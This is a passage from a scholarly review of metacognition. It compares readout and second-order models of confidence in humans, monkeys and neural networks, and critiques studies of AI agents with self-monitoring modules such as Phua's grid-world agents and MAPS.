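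In the noisy condition, which is supposed to model unawareness, the networks bet cautiously but were still four times as likely to bet high on a right answer as on a wrong one. GY also bet cautiously on faint stimuli, but his bets were unrelated to whether he was right. The simulation therefore reproduces his reluctance to bet but not his lack of insight.

The share of advantageous wagers hides this because it depends on both caution and insight. In the noisy condition, 48.5% of the networks' wagers were advantageous, well above the 39% expected if they had placed the same number of high bets at random. But a network that always bet high would have scored 78.5% with no insight. Always betting high would have beaten the actual networks in all four conditions, by the widest margin after long grammar training, where it would have scored 98% instead of 65%.

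The pre-training may explain that last gap, because it taught the second-order network to bet low whenever output and input differed. A first-order network that knows the grammar should reproduce a rule-breaking string badly, which is how it rejects the string. The rejection is correct, but the mismatch would still produce a low bet. The AUROC in this condition is also uncertain, since only 2% of the answers were wrong.

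### Which design represents accuracy

The card game simulation could not use the comparator, because an autoassociator's correct output is its input, and the cards a player sees do not show which deck is right. The first-order network instead learns from wins and losses which deck to choose, and the second-order network reads its hidden units, as in the digit simulation. The second-order network learns to bet high when the chosen card will win and low when it will lose. Pasquali and colleagues modelled low awareness by giving the second-order network a low learning rate. Good betting then lagged well behind good choices, much further than it did with a high learning rate. This matches the human curves, but any component that learns slowly would be expected to lag.

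Pasquali and colleagues claim that only the comparator design represents accuracy. They draw on Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner's distinction between representing some content and representing one's attitude to it, such as knowing it. In the card-playing network, the hidden units lie on the path from input to choice, and the second-order network's bets depend on the same patterns that produce the choice. On this account, the second-order network re-describes what the first-order network has learned but not how far to trust it, and the knowledge remains "in" the system. The comparator units lie outside that path, and their activity represents how well the first-order network has done.

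A second-order network need not lie outside the path to represent accuracy. Hidden states may well differ between solid and shaky answers, and a second-order network on the path could detect the difference if it learned to bet on correctness. A better reason to doubt that the card-playing system represents its own accuracy is that its second-order network learned to predict whether a card would pay, which is a fact about the deck. The comparator can subtract the output from the correct answer, an advantage few systems share. In most tasks, such as naming the object in a photograph, the input does not contain the correct answer, so a monitor has to estimate the error from indirect signs.

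### Preserved sensitivity and blind insight

Timmermans, Schilbach and colleagues (2012) reran the blindsight and grammar simulations in *Higher order thoughts in action*, testing the networks after every block of training. They used signal detection measures that separate sensitivity (how well bets distinguish right answers from wrong ones) from bias (the overall readiness to bet high). In the noisy blindsight condition, the networks kept their sensitivity but were strongly biased towards low bets, which agrees with the recount above.

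Timmermans and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from Persaud's data, in which GY's sensitivity itself seemed reduced. They side with later work by Morten Overgaard and colleagues, who found that blindsight patients keep their sensitivity when they can answer on a graded scale. If that is right, the mismatch may be due to the two-way bets in Persaud's experiment and not to the network.

In the grammar simulation, the bets became more sensitive as training went on, even though the second-order network was frozen. The improvement must have come from the first-order network, whose errors became a better guide to its accuracy as it learned the strings.

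The comparator may also help explain a finding called blind insight, in which some people judge artificial grammar at chance yet are more confident when they are right. The researchers, including Dienes and Seth, argued that this contradicts models in which confidence depends on the signal behind the decision, because these people had no reliable signal (PsyPost, 2014). Timmermans and colleagues point out that their first-order network is guided by a single total error, while the second-order network receives the error for each unit. Errors of (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4) have the same sum of squares, but the wagering units can weight the two positions differently. The pattern of errors might therefore indicate whether an answer is right even when the total does not. Timmermans and colleagues base this argument on what the design allows and did not simulate the experiment.

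They also name two limitations: the networks compute each response in a single step, and nothing the second-order network learns can influence the first. The networks therefore cannot revise their answers or bets, as a person in doubt could after looking again. Later researchers connected similar second-order networks to agents that learn by trial and error.

### The radical plasticity thesis

Cleeremans built these networks to illustrate his theory of consciousness, the radical plasticity thesis. *Consciousness and metarepresentation* states that a system has conscious experience if and only if it has learned about its own representations of the world. On this view, consciousness is "the brain's theory about itself". Cleeremans (2008), in *Consciousness*, adds that being conscious is a matter of degree, which depends on properties such as how strong and stable a representation is, and that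 representations gain these properties through learning.

On this account, learning first makes a representation strong, stable and distinctive enough for other parts of the brain to pick it out. The brain then unconsciously learns metarepresentations of it by the same mechanisms. These represent how the brain holds the content, for instance as something known, hoped or feared. They are usually unconscious, as in Rosenthal's theory, but they can be local to one part of the brain and much simpler than thoughts. Timmermans and colleagues extend the account, proposing that the brain learns to predict its own activity, the effects of its actions on the world, and other people's reactions.

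Cleeremans (2014), in *Connecting Conscious and Unconscious Processing*, prefers networks to symbolic programs for this purpose because a stored rule in a symbolic program does nothing until the program accesses it. The knowledge in a network's connection weights affects every computation that passes through them, although no component looks it up. He defines unconscious knowledge as this kind of influence without access. He also argues that in symbolic models all effective knowledge must be conscious, because knowledge must be accessed both to have any effect and to be conscious. That conclusion would follow if access were sufficient for awareness, but a defender of symbolic models can deny that it is. Meta-AQUA accesses its rule about barking dogs every time it reads about a barking dog, and that alone is no reason to call the program aware of the rule.

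The simulations are imperfect illustrations of the thesis, which requires a system to learn its metarepresentations. The comparator, the only part that Pasquali and colleagues credit with representing accuracy, is built in rather than learned. They call its construction "innate" in the 2009 conference version of their work. The second-order network learns only how to turn the comparator's output into a bet. The card-playing system does learn its second-order representations, but Pasquali and colleagues say that these do not represent accuracy. They suggest that over a lifetime of feedback on many tasks, such representations could become independent of any one task and work like a comparator, but none of the simulations shows this.

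The thesis also requires that the system care about its states, with emotions and motives that make some states matter more to it than others. *Consciousness and metarepresentation* says that no artificial system of its time could meet this condition, and Pasquali and colleagues also deny that their networks are conscious. GY could lose money on a bad bet, whereas a network's bad bet led at most to a small change in its weights.

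## Confidence as a readout or as a second inference

In the wagering simulations of blindsight and grammar learning, the second-order network based its bets on a comparator. Confidence may not need this extra part. When a person judges whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right, the strength of the signal behind her choice already indicates how likely she is to be right. Psychologists and neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain reads confidence from this signal or makes a second inference about its own decision. The same question arises for language models with confidence heads, extra outputs trained to predict whether the model's answer will be right.

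### Distance from the decision boundary

The readout account comes from signal detection theory, which treats perception as a decision based on a noisy signal. Suppose the true state d is +1 (rightward motion) or −1 (leftward motion), with equal probability. The observer receives a signal x, which equals d plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. She answers +1 if x is above 0 and −1 if it is below, so 0 is the decision boundary. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the true state is +1 are

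P(d = +1 | x) / P(d = −1 | x) = exp(2x/σ²).

The further x lies from the boundary, the more the odds favour one side. Her confidence, meaning the probability that her answer is right, depends only on that distance and the noise:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−2|x|/σ²)).

With σ = 1, the observer is right 84% of the time. A signal of 0.5 gives a confidence of 0.73, and a signal of 1.5 gives 0.95. To rate her confidence from 1 to 4, she needs only three cutoffs on the signal's distance from zero. The calculation is about the dots, since it gives the probability that they are moving in the direction she chose.

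On this account, confidence can never fall below 0.5, because she always gives the answer the signal favours. Confidence also cannot separate right answers from wrong ones better than the decision signal allows, which in this example limits the type-2 AUROC to 0.80. Noise in the readout could lower that score but not raise it.

It is well known that as a task gets easier, people become more confident in their right answers but less confident in their wrong ones. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, show that a plain readout produces this pattern without a second inference. When the motion is strong, the signal rarely lands on the wrong side of the boundary, and when it does, it usually lands close to the boundary, where confidence is low.

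### Monkeys that could decline to bet

Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, looked for such a readout in two monkeys. A monkey watched moving dots for 0.1 to 0.9 seconds, waited, then reported their direction by looking at one of two targets. A correct answer earned a drink. On half the trials, a third target appeared at least half a second after the dots vanished, and looking at it guaranteed a drink about 80% as large. The monkey did not know while the dots were moving whether it would have this option, so it had to decide on a direction on every trial.

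The monkeys took the sure reward more often when the motion was weak or brief. When they turned it down, they were more accurate than on comparable trials without the offer, even when the dots repeated exactly the same pattern. So their decision to take the sure reward depended both on how hard the stimulus was and on something inside them that varied from trial to trial.

Kiani and Shadlen recorded from 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where a neuron fires when the monkey plans to look at a particular place. Firing rose if the monkey was going to choose the target at that place, and fell if it was going to choose the opposite one. On trials where the monkey later took the sure reward, firing stayed at an intermediate level, even before the third target, which offered that reward, appeared. The rates varied too little between trials for this level to be an average of high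 and low trials. Another 19 neurons, which responded to the location of the third target, carried no information about whether the monkey would take the sure reward until that target appeared.

A simple model reproduced the behaviour. In the model, noisy evidence for the two directions adds up until the total reaches an upper or lower bound or the dots vanish. The sign of the total determines the choice. Confidence depends on both the total and the time taken, because strong motion tends to produce a large total quickly. The monkey takes the sure reward if its chance of being right is below some cutoff. Kiani and Shadlen fitted three parameters to other parts of the data, then used the model to predict accuracy on trials where the monkeys turned down the sure reward. The model accounted for 95% of the variance. They concluded that such bets can be explained without metacognition.

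The experiment gives good reason to think that a readout is enough for this task, but the recordings alone cannot show that the bets depended on these neurons. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* reports that using light to suppress motion-sensitive neurons earlier in the pathway shifted monkeys' choices and bets together, though only temporarily. Either a single shared signal or two signals fed by the same sensory neurons would produce that result.

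In *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* (2023), an artificial neural network that learned a similar task with an opt-out also learned to represent choice and confidence with one common variable.

### Evidence after the decision

If a decision ends when the evidence reaches a fixed bound, the total evidence at that moment is nearly the same for correct and incorrect decisions, so it contains almost no information about accuracy. *Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior* describes one such model, in which confidence measured at the moment of decision separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The separation improved when evidence kept accumulating for longer after the decision.

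Timothy Pleskac and Jerome Busemeyer built a model of this kind in 2010. In a simplified version with unit noise, an observer who receives a first signal of 0.4 answers +1 with a confidence of 0.69. A second, independent signal of −1.0 then brings the total to −0.6, and the probability that her answer was right falls to 0.23. She has detected a probable error, but she is still only reading evidence about the dots, now from a larger sample. Her total includes everything that led to the decision, so her choice of +1 gives her no further information about which way they moved.

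Another solution models the decision as a race between two totals, one for each direction. The winning total is always at its bound when the race ends, so confidence has to depend on how far behind the losing total is. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, tested this idea by reanalysing simultaneous recordings of many LIP neurons. They trained a simple decoder to predict whether the monkey's choice was correct from the neurons' activity just before its response. The prediction was better when the neurons represented the winner (AUROC 0.72) than when they represented the loser.

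The winning neurons' average firing was the same regardless of motion strength, but individual neurons differed. Some fired more after strong motion and others after slow decisions, and the decoder could combine both signals. This supports a readout from many neurons and counts against one based on a single total. However, these monkeys never reported confidence, so the result shows only that the information was available, not that the brain uses it as the decoder did.

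### Inferring how one's own decision went

The models so far assume that confidence has access to the evidence behind the decision. Fleming and Daw drop this assumption. In their second-order model, one signal, X_act, determines the action a, and another signal, X_conf, is available for judging confidence. The two have correlation ρ. They might run through separate pathways, or X_conf might be a later and noisier copy of X_act. Confidence is the probability that the action matches the true state, given the second signal and the action:

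confidence = P(d = a | X_conf, a).

If the action is +1, the odds that it is right are the product of two ratios:

[P(X_conf | d = +1) / P(X_conf | d = −1)] × [P(a = +1 | X_conf, d = +1) / P(a = +1 | X_conf, d = −1)].

The first ratio gives the evidence from the confidence signal, and the second gives the evidence from the action. The action is informative because it depended on a signal, X_act, that the observer cannot see when judging confidence. To compute the second ratio, the observer has to average over the possible values of X_act, which requires an estimate of how noisy both signals are and how strongly they are correlated.

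Take unit noise in both signals and ρ = 0, so that the noise in one is unrelated to the noise in the other. The first ratio is then exp(2X_conf). The action is right 84.1% of the time, so the second is 0.841/0.159 = 5.30. When the action is +1:

| Confidence signal | Odds that the action was right | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.30 | 0.84 |
| −0.5 | 5.30 × 0.368 = 1.95 | 0.66 |
| −1.5 | 5.30 × 0.050 = 0.26 | 0.21 |

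A confidence signal of −0.5 favours the other answer, but the observer knows that her actions are usually right, so she still thinks this one was probably right. Below −0.83, the contrary evidence outweighs the action, so at −1.5 she concludes that she has made a mistake. She would detect 57% of her errors and wrongly suspect 3% of her right answers. A readout of the decision signal alone would detect no errors, because an action of +1 means the decision signal was above 0.

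In this example, the second-order observer has a type-2 AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.80 for the readout, although both are right equally often. Tripling the noise in the confidence signal lowers the second-order figure to 0.68. The second-order model can therefore describe people whose insight is better or worse than their performance would suggest. If the two signals are equally noisy and ρ rises to 1, the signals become identical, the action adds no information, and the model reduces to a readout.

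Fleming and Daw introduce the calculation with two people, one who acts and one who rates the other's performance, and then apply the same equations within one person. The inference is about the decision system, but the equations do not mark the decision as the observer's own. The model also does not learn, and Fleming and Daw supply its estimates of noise and correlation. The confidence value it outputs does not feed back into the decision, though they suggest that people use confidence to correct mistakes or decide whether to deliberate.

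### Mistakes and actions

People often notice at once that they have pressed the wrong button, and an electrical brain signal accompanies such errors at about the time of the press. Confidence therefore cannot be only a simple readout at the moment of decision. Evidence that arrives after the decision can also reveal a mistake, so noticing errors does not by itself favour the second-order model. But the speed is harder to explain if more evidence has to accumulate first, so Fleming and Daw think that some error detection requires a parallel signal.

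The models differ more clearly on how acting affects confidence. In the second-order model, an action is evidence about whether the decision was correct, so people should judge their accuracy better after responding than before. Marta Siedlecka and colleagues tested this with anagrams. Some participants decided whether a word was the solution and then rated their confidence, while others saw the word and rated their confidence before deciding. Confidence separated right from wrong answers better in those who decided first. Their confidence was also lower on average, as the model predicted, but not significantly. Fleming and Daw learned of these data only after making their prediction. However, deciding first also allows more time to think before the rating, so evidence accumulated after the decision could produce the same improvement.

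In another experiment, Fleming and colleagues manipulated the action system directly by applying a magnetic pulse to the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, while people made difficult visual judgements. People's confidence in correct answers fell when the pulse was incongruent with their response and rose when it was congruent, but their accuracy did not change. A readout from the visual evidence cannot explain this effect. The result fits the second-order model, though Fleming and Daw describe it only as potentially consistent.

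### When confidence and accuracy come apart

Damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex can make people's confidence a poorer guide to their accuracy without changing their accuracy. Magnetic stimulation of another prefrontal area altered confidence but not performance. When researchers chemically inactivated part of a monkey's pulvinar, a structure deep in the brain, the monkey opted out more often but judged motion just as accurately.

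These cases imply that confidence depends on something beyond the process that makes the choice. That could be a second signal, or a readout that damage has made noisy or biased. A noisy readout cannot explain the opposite result, that people's confidence sometimes separates right from wrong answers better than an ideal readout could. Fleming and Daw say they see this routinely in their data. Other researchers had attributed such results to estimation error or to decision boundaries that shift between trials, and evidence gathered after the decision could also explain them.

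Ordinary changes to a stimulus or task can also separate confidence from accuracy. In *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, Rahnev (2026) counts well over 50 perception studies that report this. In one, people saw left-tilted and right-tilted gratings laid over each other and judged which had more contrast. Raising the contrast of both made people more confident even when accuracy was matched. This is hard to explain if confidence is a readout of the difference in contrast, but a second inference does not obviously predict it either. The effect would follow if people overweighted evidence for the option they chose. Some other studies found the reverse effect, and Rahnev concludes that several mechanisms can separate confidence from accuracy.

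A more direct test is to check whether confidence is lowest at the boundary where choices switch from one answer to the other. *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* (2025) compared the point of lowest confidence with the switch point when people judged the lengths of lines. An illusion that makes lines look longer or shorter moved the point of lowest confidence more than the switch point. Changing how often each answer was correct, or how much it was rewarded, moved the switch point more. The reward result is the least surprising, because someone may choose an answer for its reward without thinking it more likely. Still, confidence in these experiments did not simply reflect distance from the boundary where choices switched.

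### Fitting the models to ratings

Shekhar and Rahnev (2023), in *How Do Humans Give Confidence?*, fitted 14 models to three large sets of choices and confidence ratings from a total of 124 people. The second-order model, which they believed no one had fitted to real data before, was not the best model for any of the three. In two, the best model was a readout with extra noise that grows with distance from the decision boundary. In the third, it was a model in which confidence depends only on evidence for the chosen answer. A new model that combined the growing noise with confidence based partly on how visible the stimulus was did better than either.

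These results favour modified readouts for simple perceptual judgements. But Shekhar and Rahnev deliberately used experiments that varied either nothing or, in two cases, only the difficulty. They left out response times and did not compare ratings made before and after an action, where the second-order model makes its most distinctive prediction.

The extra noise may not be specific to confidence. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* (2026) applied the same noise model to ordinary choices in which cues about likely answers or rewards shifted the boundary. The amount of noise was similar to that in confidence judgments, which makes the noise weaker evidence for a separate metacognitive system.

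Most of this work uses tasks with two possible answers, but *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* (Shekhar, Fung and colleagues, 2025) used eight. Sixty people identified noisy handwritten digits from 1 to 8 and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The researchers modelled them with RTNet, an image-recognition network that processes the same image repeatedly, with randomly varying weights each time, and adds up the evidence for each digit until one total reaches a threshold. They then calculated confidence from the final totals in seven ways and compared how well each fit the human ratings using AIC, a score where lower is better.

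| Basis of confidence | AIC above the best |
|---|---|
| Difference in evidence between the top two digits | 0 |
| Probability of the chosen digit minus the average of the rest | 11.6 |
| Difference in probability between the top two digits | 15.7 |
| How evenly probability is spread over all digits (entropy) | 22.4 |
| Evidence for the chosen digit alone | 58.7 |
| Evidence normalized across all digits (softmax) | 69.8 |
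| Probability of the chosen digit | 80.6 |

The top-two difference performed best, which suggests that people ignore most of the alternatives and do not convert evidence into probabilities. Shekhar and colleagues note that softmax, the usual measure of a neural network's confidence, may still be better for judging how reliable a network is, because it uses all the available evidence.

All seven methods are readouts, so the study compares versions of the readout account without testing it against a second inference. RTNet's design may also have put one method at a disadvantage. The winning total is always near the threshold, so the evidence for the chosen digit can vary only a little. The top-two difference then depends mostly on the runner-up, much as it does in the race model that Zylberberg and Shadlen's recordings are evidence against. The researchers also tuned the network to average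 human performance and fitted only the cutoffs between ratings to each person.

### Learning how noisy one's own signals are

A readout must also take noise into account to give accurate confidence. Suppose an observer receives a signal of 1 and believes that her noise is 1, when it is really 2. She will be 88% confident that she is right, but the true probability is 62%. Fleming and Daw show that mistaken beliefs about how noisy the two signals are, or how correlated they are, can produce many patterns of over- and underconfidence. They leave open how people learn these beliefs.

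Peters and Azimi Asrari propose that the brain estimates its own noise by a kind of Bayesian inference. It combines an estimate of how uncertain its current representation is with what it has learned to expect in similar conditions:

P(uncertainty | estimate) ∝ P(estimate | uncertainty) × P(uncertainty).

The last term represents the learned expectation. If someone expects their peripheral vision to be clearer than it is, their confidence there will be too high even if their current estimate is unbiased. Peters and Winter found in 2022 that errors in such expectations could explain differences between accuracy and confidence across the visual field. But the underlying findings Rahnev cites are mixed, with some studies finding overconfidence in peripheral vision, others underconfidence, and others no difference.

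Peters and Azimi Asrari studied the learned expectation itself, using brain scans of people who were learning to produce a target pattern of brain activity. The participants did not know the target and saw only a circle whose size showed how close they had come. The researchers used the scans to train a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from patterns step by step. The noise distributions it learned captured differences in how well people did the task. This fits the researchers' suggestion that people succeed by learning about their own neural noise, but a model can learn the statistics of someone's brain activity even if that person's brain does not represent them.

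The proposal is relevant to what counts as self-representation. Distance from a decision boundary indicates how reliable an answer is without separately representing the system's reliability. A learned estimate of noise is about the system's own signals, and it can become wrong about them without any change in how the system represents the world. A system could use such an estimate in either a readout or a second inference, so this distinction does not settle which one the brain performs.

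### The state of the dispute

The evidence is strong against the simplest readout, in which confidence is a fixed function of the signal at the moment of choice, but weaker against readouts that include extra noise, stimulus visibility or evidence that arrives after the choice. These more complex readouts explain most confidence ratings in simple tasks and can account for some error detection. The best reason to add a second inference is that actions, and stimulation of the brain areas that prepare them, seem to change confidence. People may use different methods in different tasks. Fleming and Daw do not claim that every confidence report requires the second-order calculation.

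They suggest a test that could help distinguish their model from an earlier one by Yoonhee Jang and colleagues, which also has two correlated signals. In their model, a closer correlation makes people worse at judging their own decisions, because the confidence signal then tends to repeat the decision signal's mistakes. In Jang's model, which compares the confidence signal directly with fixed cutoffs, a closer correlation makes people better at it. Fitting ratings from simple tasks may not be enough to choose between the two. When Shekhar and Rahnev checked whether their method could tell the 14 models apart, it could reliably distinguish all but Jang's.

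## Agents with a separate monitoring network

Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, used lesions to test whether an artificial agent's confidence depends on a dedicated second-order network. Such a lesion can disable a single component and leave all other weights unchanged, whereas brain damage and magnetic stimulation rarely affect only the part of the brain that judges a decision.

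### Phua's grid-world agents

The agent moves around a small grid and sees a 7 × 7 patch of it. One of two cues appears briefly through noise, and the agent has to remember the cue and go to the matching zone. On half the trials, it then outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. A value above 0.5 counts as a bet, which wins a point if the agent chose the right zone and loses one if it chose the wrong zone.

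A recurrent network with 64 units carries information from one step to the next and writes to a shared workspace of four slots. A policy reads the workspace and scores seven actions. The self-model is an additional module that reads 89 numbers: the 64 recurrent units, a 16-number summary of the workspace, the seven action scores and two measures of uncertainty. It outputs a 64-number summary, which a confidence head turns into a single value ĉ.

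Phua trained the policy to imitate a program that knows the right answers. The confidence head had its own loss,

L = −[y log ĉ + (1 − y) log(1 − ĉ)],

where y is 1 if the agent's own intended answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The self-model therefore learned to predict the agent's mistakes, not the program's behaviour. In this experiment the policy did not use the self-model's output.

Phua trained 20 agents from different random seeds and tested each one intact and with the self-model's summary replaced by zeros. Replacing the summary lowered accuracy only from 88.5% to 88.2%, but type-2 AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.50. Phua compares the agents without the summary to people with blindsight and concludes that metacognition in these agents depends on the self-model, as higher-order theories predict.

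### What follows from the wiring

Both halves of this result follow from how Phua connected the parts. The confidence head's only input is the summary, so when the summary is always zero, the head gives the same confidence on every trial. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is then a tie, which makes the AUROC exactly 0.50, as it was in all 20 seeds. The policy reads the workspace directly, so removing the self-model could hardly affect accuracy. Any network would show the same pattern if its confidence output lost its only input.

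The comparison with blindsight is also loose. The lesioned agents' confidence was about 0.54, above the cutoff for a bet, so a typical lesioned agent would bet on every trial, whereas the blindsight patient GY often bet low even when he was right. Phua calls the result a double dissociation, but that would require another lesion that impairs accuracy and spares confidence.

An overconfident system can score well on the AUROC, although Phua describes it as a measure of "metacognitive calibration". *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models that all overestimated their accuracy, yet their confidence generally separated correct responses from incorrect ones better than chance.

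### Which controls carry evidence

Phua also replaced the summary with noise or shuffled it, and the AUROC again fell to about 0.50. This shows that the head needs more than just some varying input, which was already likely because a summary unrelated to the current trial cannot indicate whether the current answer is right.

The comparison with a linear compression is more informative, because either method could have performed better. Phua found that the self-model's summary varied along only about two independent directions, and compared it with a principal component analysis of the same effective size, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The self-model's summary predicted correctness better, by 5.1% in AUROC, which is evidence that the module learned something specific to correctness. But the linear compression did nearly as well without any training on correctness,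 so much of the information about whether an answer is right must already lie in the main patterns of first-order activity.

Another control removed the workspace and left the self-model intact. The AUROC was 0.49, compared with 0.86 for intact agents. (The figure for intact agents is below 0.92 here because a few made no errors, which leaves their AUROC undefined, and Phua counted them as 0.50.) The self-model still received the recurrent units, so the wiring did not guarantee this result, which shows that the self-model's confidence depended on the state of the workspace. However, removing the workspace also deprived the policy of its input, so it changed which answers were right as well as what information reached the self-model. The agents without a workspace declined to bet on only 14% of trials, even though their confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This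 counts against Phua's interpretation that an agent with nothing to monitor does not become overconfident.

The most telling case is a single agent whose AUROC was about 0.5, or chance level, even with its self-model intact. A linear probe, a weighted sum trained to predict correctness, did better when applied directly to the workspace. Phua concludes that the self-model cannot use information the workspace does not contain. But if the probe found some information about correctness in the workspace, the self-model had lost it.

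### What would show that a self-model is needed

The self-model and the confidence head together compute one function of 89 numbers, and the self-model can be seen as that function's hidden layers. To show that agents need a self-model, a researcher would have to compare them with agents that lack one but receive the same confidence training. Phua's agents without a self-model score about 0.50, but only the agents with one received confidence training.

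The simplest comparison is with the gap between the policy's top two action scores, which needs no extra training and resembles the readouts that best fit human ratings in the digit experiment. A stronger comparison would train a confidence head directly on the 89 numbers, with the same loss and about the same number of weights. If either method matched 0.92 across many seeds, a separate self-model would be unnecessary for this task. If the self-model outperformed both, including under kinds of noise absent from training, that would be evidence that it contributes something they do not.

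Retraining the self-model without the action scores would test a different claim. In Fleming and Daw's second-order model, the action provides evidence about the decision, so removing this input should make confidence judgments less accurate, unless the other inputs already provide the same information.

Lesions are also more informative when the designer did not choose the wiring, because cutting a channel can then reveal a role that no one assigned in advance. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes a small self-monitoring circuit that arose through task learning. In this circuit, a mismatch with what the agent intended permits a correction, and another channel supplies its content.

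### A benefit without monitoring

Phua's agents with a self-model also tolerated more noise added to the workspace. Agents without one fell to 75% accuracy when the noise was only 4% of the signal, while agents with one stayed above 75% even at 50%. This robustness is not evidence of monitoring, because the agents were just as robust with the self-model switched off and the policy reading the workspace directly.

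The self-model was therefore not filtering the noise during the test. The confidence loss may have protected the network by also changing the states that the module reads. In a small trial with five seeds, a learned compression of the same size, trained without the confidence loss, gave no such protection. Adding a monitor can thus improve a network even if the network never uses the monitor's output, so experiments that measure only task performance are harder to interpret.

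### MAPS

MAPS, the Metacognitive Architecture for Perceptual and Social Learning, applies the betting networks of 2010 to reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards. Pasquali and Cleeremans are among its authors. The fullest account is a master's thesis by Vargas Mazuera (2025), *Metacognitive Architecture for Perceptual and Social Systems*, which includes an article prepared for a journal.

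The first-order network in the single-player version estimates the long-run reward of each action. To build a comparator, MAPS takes the features X that feed the hidden layer and uses the hidden state to reconstruct them as X̂. As in 2010, the second-order network reads the difference, X − X̂, and bets high or low. It learns to bet high when the latest reward r exceeds a moving average of rewards m, which the program updates as

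m ← 0.45r + 0.55m.

The target is now whether the latest reward exceeds the average, rather than whether the first-order response was right. In a game whose only rewards are 0 and 1, this is almost the same as whether the agent has just scored. The bets therefore track events in the game more than the quality of the agent's decisions.

The second-order network can affect play only through training, because the gradient of its loss also adjusts the first-order network. Its bets are not used to calculate action values, so they cannot change a move directly. By contrast, the controller in *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) monitors an agent's learning signals, keeps a running estimate of how much to trust them, and adjusts learning accordingly.

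The other addition is a cascade model, which lets activation build up over 50 passes instead of one. On each pass, a unit's new activation is 2% of its current input plus 98% of its previous activation. But in the thesis's equations for the single-player agent, the first pass sets the hidden state to its full value. Later passes on the same frame average that value with itself, so 50 passes produce the same state as one. If the program follows these equations, gradual build-up cannot explain any improvement in play.

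### Which component produced the gains

Vargas Mazuera tested the components separately and together on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, and Melting Pot, a set of multi-agent games. The table gives average rewards over three seeds. The first five rows show MinAtar games after a million training steps, and the rest show Melting Pot games after 300,000. The last column gives results for an actor-critic agent, a standard design in which one part chooses actions and another estimates how good they are.

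| Game | Baseline | Cascade only | Second-order network only | Both (MAPS) | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Asterix | 2.5 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Breakout | 6.1 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 8.1 | 11.7 |
| Space Invaders | 19.7 | 29.6 | 21.0 | 26.8 | 59.3 |
| Freeway | 29.0 | 32.6 | 25.0 | 34.2 | 0.2 |
| Harvest Partnership | 29.2 | 27.2 | 29.0 | 34.5 | 24.6 |
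| Harvest Closed | 19.5 | 26.1 | 19.2 | 25.2 | 39.4 |
| Chemistry | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Territory Inside Out | 57.9 | 42.0 | 54.0 | 48.5 | 102.0 |

The thesis counts differences as significant when their T-score, the difference divided by its estimated error, is as low as 2.07, but the usual threshold with three seeds per group is 2.78. By that standard, MAPS beat the baseline in five of the nine games, and the second-order network alone beat it in none. The cascade alone did at least as well as MAPS in Space Invaders and Harvest Closed. MAPS clearly outperformed both of its components only in Seaquest and Harvest Partnership.

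The thesis also claims that MAPS outperforms the actor-critic agent in every MinAtar game, but the comparison uses each agent's T-score against the baseline. A large gain that varies between seeds can have a lower T-score than a small, steady one. The actor-critic agent earned much higher rewards than MAPS in Breakout and Space Invaders, and higher rewards in three of the four Melting Pot games.

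On simple perceptual tasks, with 500 seeds per condition, the cascade again accounted for most of the improvement. In the blindsight task, the cascade raised accuracy from 95% to 97%, and adding the second-order network left it at 97%. In the grammar task with little training, accuracy was 54% for the baseline, 57% with the second-order network, 61% with the cascade and 62% with both.

An earlier version, *MAPS* (2025), used that name for a design with the cascade in both networks. It supports two of the later findings. With half as many training steps, the combination helped in Seaquest, and the second-order network alone raised the Asterix score from 0.7 to 1.9. The Asterix result is the best evidence that the second-order network helps by itself. But in the earlier version, the second-order network also helped in Territory Inside Out, where it made no significant difference in the thesis's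 shorter runs.

The small number of seeds is due to long training times. The second-order network added only 7% to training time on MinAtar, but MAPS as a whole took about ten times as long as the baseline. According to a workshop version in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), the slowest design took about six days per million steps for each seed.

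### Tests with stronger controls

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of MAPS, but Xie (2026) ran a similar test with 20 seeds in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*. Xie's agents look for food and avoid predators, and their score is the amount of food eaten per death. Some agents had extra modules that output confidence, surprise and predictions of the agent's own states. In a harder version of the task, agents that received these outputs as optional inputs scored 0.90, compared with 1.03 for agents without the modules.

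The agents had learned to ignore the modules. Confidence hardly varied, and artificially changing it by 0.5 barely affected which actions the agents chose. Xie then wired the modules' outputs into the agent, so that low confidence increased exploration and the policy received the self-predictions. The score rose to 1.08, which was not significantly better than the score without modules. A slightly larger network without modules scored 1.18.

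Xie concludes that self-monitoring should be part of the pathway that produces decisions. But Xie's confidence output had no training target of its own, so it wasn't trained to track success. Phua's agents learned informative confidence but didn't use it. A fair test of whether monitoring helps an agent would need a confidence output that learns to predict errors and also affects what the agent does next.

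Arrabal-Campos, Montoya and colleagues (2026), in *Where Cognition Lives*, came closer to such a test with small networks that solve puzzles and can spend more or fewer steps on each. Every puzzle has a stake of 1 or 8, unrelated to its content. Training the network with the stake wired into its stopping mechanism did not teach it to spend more steps on valuable puzzles. An explicit rule did better, choosing the number of steps n that maximizes

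stake × P(success | n) − λn,

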